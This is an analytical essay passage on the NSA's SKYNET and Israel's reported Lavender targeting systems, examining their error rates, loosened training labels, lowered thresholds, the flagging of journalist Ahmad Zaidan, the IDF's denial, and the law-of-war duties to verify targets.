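|---|---|---|---|---|
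| Random ranking | None | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 (expected) |
| Average profile, all features | Known couriers | 20% | 11 million | – |
| Random forest | Known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest | Known couriers and phones from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the third method would find 500 of them along with 99,000 other people, a precision of 0.5 percent. The fourth would find 500 along with 4,400 others, a precision of about 10 percent. With only 100 couriers, the fourth method's precision would be about 1 percent. These are counts of phones above a threshold that the analysts used for testing, and they don't show how many people the NSA treated as suspects. The analysts concentrated on the top few hundred.

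The rates are also uncertain. With only seven examples, the threshold that caught half of them might catch between about 18 and 82 percent of all couriers. The 0.008 percent false positive rate is based on eight of the 100,000 comparison phones. If the analysts had also used those 100,000 phones in training, which is unclear, the real rate was probably higher, because a random forest can memorise its training examples.

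An average false positive rate can also hide large differences in risk between groups. If 1 percent of the phones belonged to people who often travelled the couriers' routes, such as drivers, traders and reporters, and all 99,000 false positives came from that group, 18 percent of its members would be above the threshold.

### A looser label and a better score

The improvement from 0.18 to 0.008 percent came from adding training examples. The NSA searched its intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in the matching reports, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Some of these numbers may have belonged to real couriers, but a report about a courier can also mention his brother or the people he visited. Choosing numbers by their travel patterns would have made the model rely more heavily on travel.

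The extra examples made the results slightly worse on one other measure, which rewards placing a known courier very near the top. But the number of phones in the top 500 that the NSA was already monitoring rose from 5 to 21, and the analysts took this as a sign they were "on the right track".

The people under surveillance were not necessarily couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the surveillance list included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". A model could do well on this test by finding anyone who interested American intelligence. SKYNET is therefore a real example of designers loosening a label and getting better test results. Without an independent list of couriers, nobody can tell whether the looser label also made the model better at finding couriers.

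### The journalist with a courier's travel pattern

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide about Zaidan describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several times and covered the wedding of bin Laden's son. Files from bin Laden's house suggest that al-Qaeda dealt with Zaidan as a journalist. In 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to offer suggestions for Zaidan's planned documentary only indirectly and not to get involved in how he made it. A reporter covering al-Qaeda has to visit the same cities as its couriers and talk to some of the same people, and phone records do not show why.

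The slide included Zaidan's number in a terrorist watch-list database, so the government apparently already had a file on him, and SKYNET probably did not create the suspicion. The NSA would not explain why he was on the list. If his denial is true, he was wrongly flagged twice, first by whoever put him on the list and then by the model. Yet the analysts presented his high score as evidence that the model worked.

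### Whether SKYNET led to drone strikes

The United States was carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan at the time. Former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations. According to The Intercept, other leaked documents show that metadata and phone tracking often helped to identify drone targets. SKYNET's results may therefore have contributed to strikes, but this evidence does not connect any strike to a SKYNET score.

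Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says it is unlikely that SKYNET chose targets by itself and much more likely that analysts and commanders used metadata as one of several sources. The slides fit that view, since they call the results preliminary and describe people reviewing the output. An intelligence agency may also gain more by following a courier to his employer than by killing him.

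Zaidan sued in 2017, arguing that his place on the SKYNET list meant he was also on the government's "Kill List" of people it could target. A federal judge dismissed his claim the next year as too speculative. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018), the judge was not persuaded that everyone in an intelligence database is on the Kill List. The judge decided only whether Zaidan could sue, not how the government used SKYNET.

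### Lavender as the officers described it

*'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. All had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

In earlier wars, according to the officers, the Israeli military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a lengthy check of each case. In this war, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. This widened the stated target before any model was involved. It also meant the military needed tens of thousands of names it did not have, because Israel had not routinely tracked junior members.

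Lavender reportedly learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

The officers did not list the features Lavender used. The best clues are in *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom the investigation identified as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes how to build a "target machine" with hundreds or thousands of features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. It recommends combining phone contacts, social media connections, photographs and battlefield information, since "the more information, and the more variety, the better".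 But it does not mention Lavender, so the real system may have used different features.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names Lavender had selected. They judged 90 percent of them correct, and the military then approved general use of the list. After that, according to the officers, nobody had to examine the evidence behind a junior target. One officer, "B.", described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm the person was a man. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so the officers assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake.

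This check would have removed women but left every wrongly selected man. If the system were equally likely to select a male and a female outsider, roughly one such man would remain on the list for each woman removed.

At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people as potential targets, according to B. The number changed constantly because it depended "on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is".

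### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. In April 2024 they denied using AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist, according to Fortune (2024). In June they published a fuller response, IDF (2024), last updated on October 19, 2026. In it, they say it is completely false that Lavender and a related tool, Habsora, autonomously select targets, or that the military uses them to strike targets in violation of international law.

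The military describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of terrorist organisations in Gaza, to direct analysts to relevant information and reduce their mistakes. It says staff regularly update the database and verify its data. It also says that Lavender is not a list of confirmed militants whom the military may attack, and that it produces no intelligence an analyst could not otherwise obtain.

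The IDF also said that a trained analyst must then identify each target, and that being in the database can't be the only reason. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's conclusion. A commander, who is not one of the intelligence officers, then decides whether to strike after considering legal, operational and humanitarian questions. The military advantage and expected harm to civilians must be assessed separately for every strike, and the rules forbid approving strikes by category.

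The accounts differ partly because the military describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Whether Lavender scores people is a factual dispute, and this distinction doesn't settle it. The officers have some support on this point. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. He said that the military had used it in 2021 and added, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture and its slides. The speaker also stressed that people made the final decisions, and he may have been describing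 a different system.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses the reported version of Lavender as a legal example without assuming that the report is correct.

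### Why 10 percent may understate the errors

If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been misidentified. The true number could be considerably higher, depending on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so police officers and ministry staff could be affiliated with it without being fighters.

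Let *c* be the share of the names marked correct that actually belonged to civilians. The true error rate is then

1 − 0.9(1 − *c*) = 0.1 + 0.9*c*.

Suppose the checkers examined 1,000 names and marked 900 as correct, but 150 of those 900 were police officers or civil servants. Then *c* is one-sixth and the true error rate is 25 percent, or 9,250 of 37,000 people. The checkers would have reported 10 percent even if they had applied their definition perfectly.

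The figure also applies only to the threshold used at the time of the check, which is not public. As another invented example, suppose 10 percent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people are not militants, and 40 percent of the next 17,000 are not. Lowering the threshold to include the second group would raise the error rate from 10 to 24 percent.

The 10 percent error rate also doesn't include bystanders, so a strike on a correctly identified militant could kill his whole family without raising it. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the military allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

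### Features, labels and thresholds

Of the explanations for widening, the officers' accounts most directly support a lowered threshold. According to B., superiors constantly demanded more targets, and on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system also began to select police officers and civil defence workers. B. does not clearly distinguish the required score from the definition of an operative, so their effects are hard to separate, but the purpose of either change was to get more names rather than to make the model more accurate.

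The only direct testimony about the labels comes from a source who had worked with the data science team. The source said that the training data used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, and worried that this would lead the model to select other people who communicated like civilians.

Suppose, for example, that 10 percent of militants call government offices every day, compared with 90 percent of ministry staff and 3 percent of the general population. If everyone in the training examples is a militant, daily calls are 3.3 times as common among them as in the population. If a fifth are ministry staff, 26 percent of the group call daily, and the habit looks 8.7 times as common among militants. The model would then treat daily calls as much stronger evidence that someone is a militant, and a health department clerk who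 makes them would get a higher score.

The evidence about features is indirect. The officers said that Lavender sometimes selected militants' relatives and other people whose communication patterns resembled a militant's, as one would expect from a model that uses contacts and shared groups. But the examples of network features come from the book, not the officers. Nobody has published a comparison of the list with and without these features, so it is unclear whether they added more relatives or improved the ranking and so kept other civilians off the list.

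Many errors may have happened simply because phones changed hands. If a militant gave his phone to his son, his brother or a stranger, the military could bomb the new owner. B. said this happened often and accounted for "most of the mistakes caused by Lavender", according to Common Dreams. The model could have been right about the phone's previous user, so preventing the mistake would have required checking who was carrying the phone rather than improving the features or the label.

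The SKYNET slides document a looser label and show that travel features gave a journalist a high score. They contain no sign that the NSA lowered a threshold to meet a quota.

### Whom the law of war allows an army to target

The IDF's procedures allow attacks on people identified as members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or as directly participating in hostilities. In a war between states, members of the enemy's armed forces are also lawful targets. Other people are civilians, whom an army may not deliberately attack. Police officers and civil defence workers are therefore protected unless they also belong to the fighting force or take a direct part in hostilities.

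Being related to a militant or sharing a messaging group with one does not meet this test. The law of war therefore protects people flagged merely for knowing a suspect, whom discrimination law generally does not help. But this protection depends on the attacker correctly judging a person's role. Just Security warns that heavy use of metadata could in practice replace a test of what people do with a test of whom they know. SKYNET's stated target also differs from the legal category, because membership in a suspect network is not enough to make someone a lawful target.

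Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. When the SKYNET slides became news, the U.S. Defense Department's law of war manual rejected that presumption as a legal obligation, but a 2023 revision adopted its own presumption. The law does not set a percentage for how much doubt is acceptable. According to Just Security, there is no reason to treat a model's output as inherently different from an informant's tip, which can also be wrong.

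Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but Wolf thinks this duty is probably also part of customary law, which binds states regardless. He argues that it applies to every stage at which a civilian could become a target by mistake, including deciding which group the army may attack, choosing the features, classifying each person, and confirming that the person at a given location is the one on the list. A mistake at one stage can undo a careful decision at an earlier one, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building.

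"Feasible" leaves room for military needs. Wolf acknowledges that officers who spend more time on each name can review fewer of them, and that a stricter standard lets more real militants escape. Those drawbacks could help defend the 20-second check, but they would not explain training a model on civil defence workers, because removing those workers from the data beforehand would not have slowed any review.
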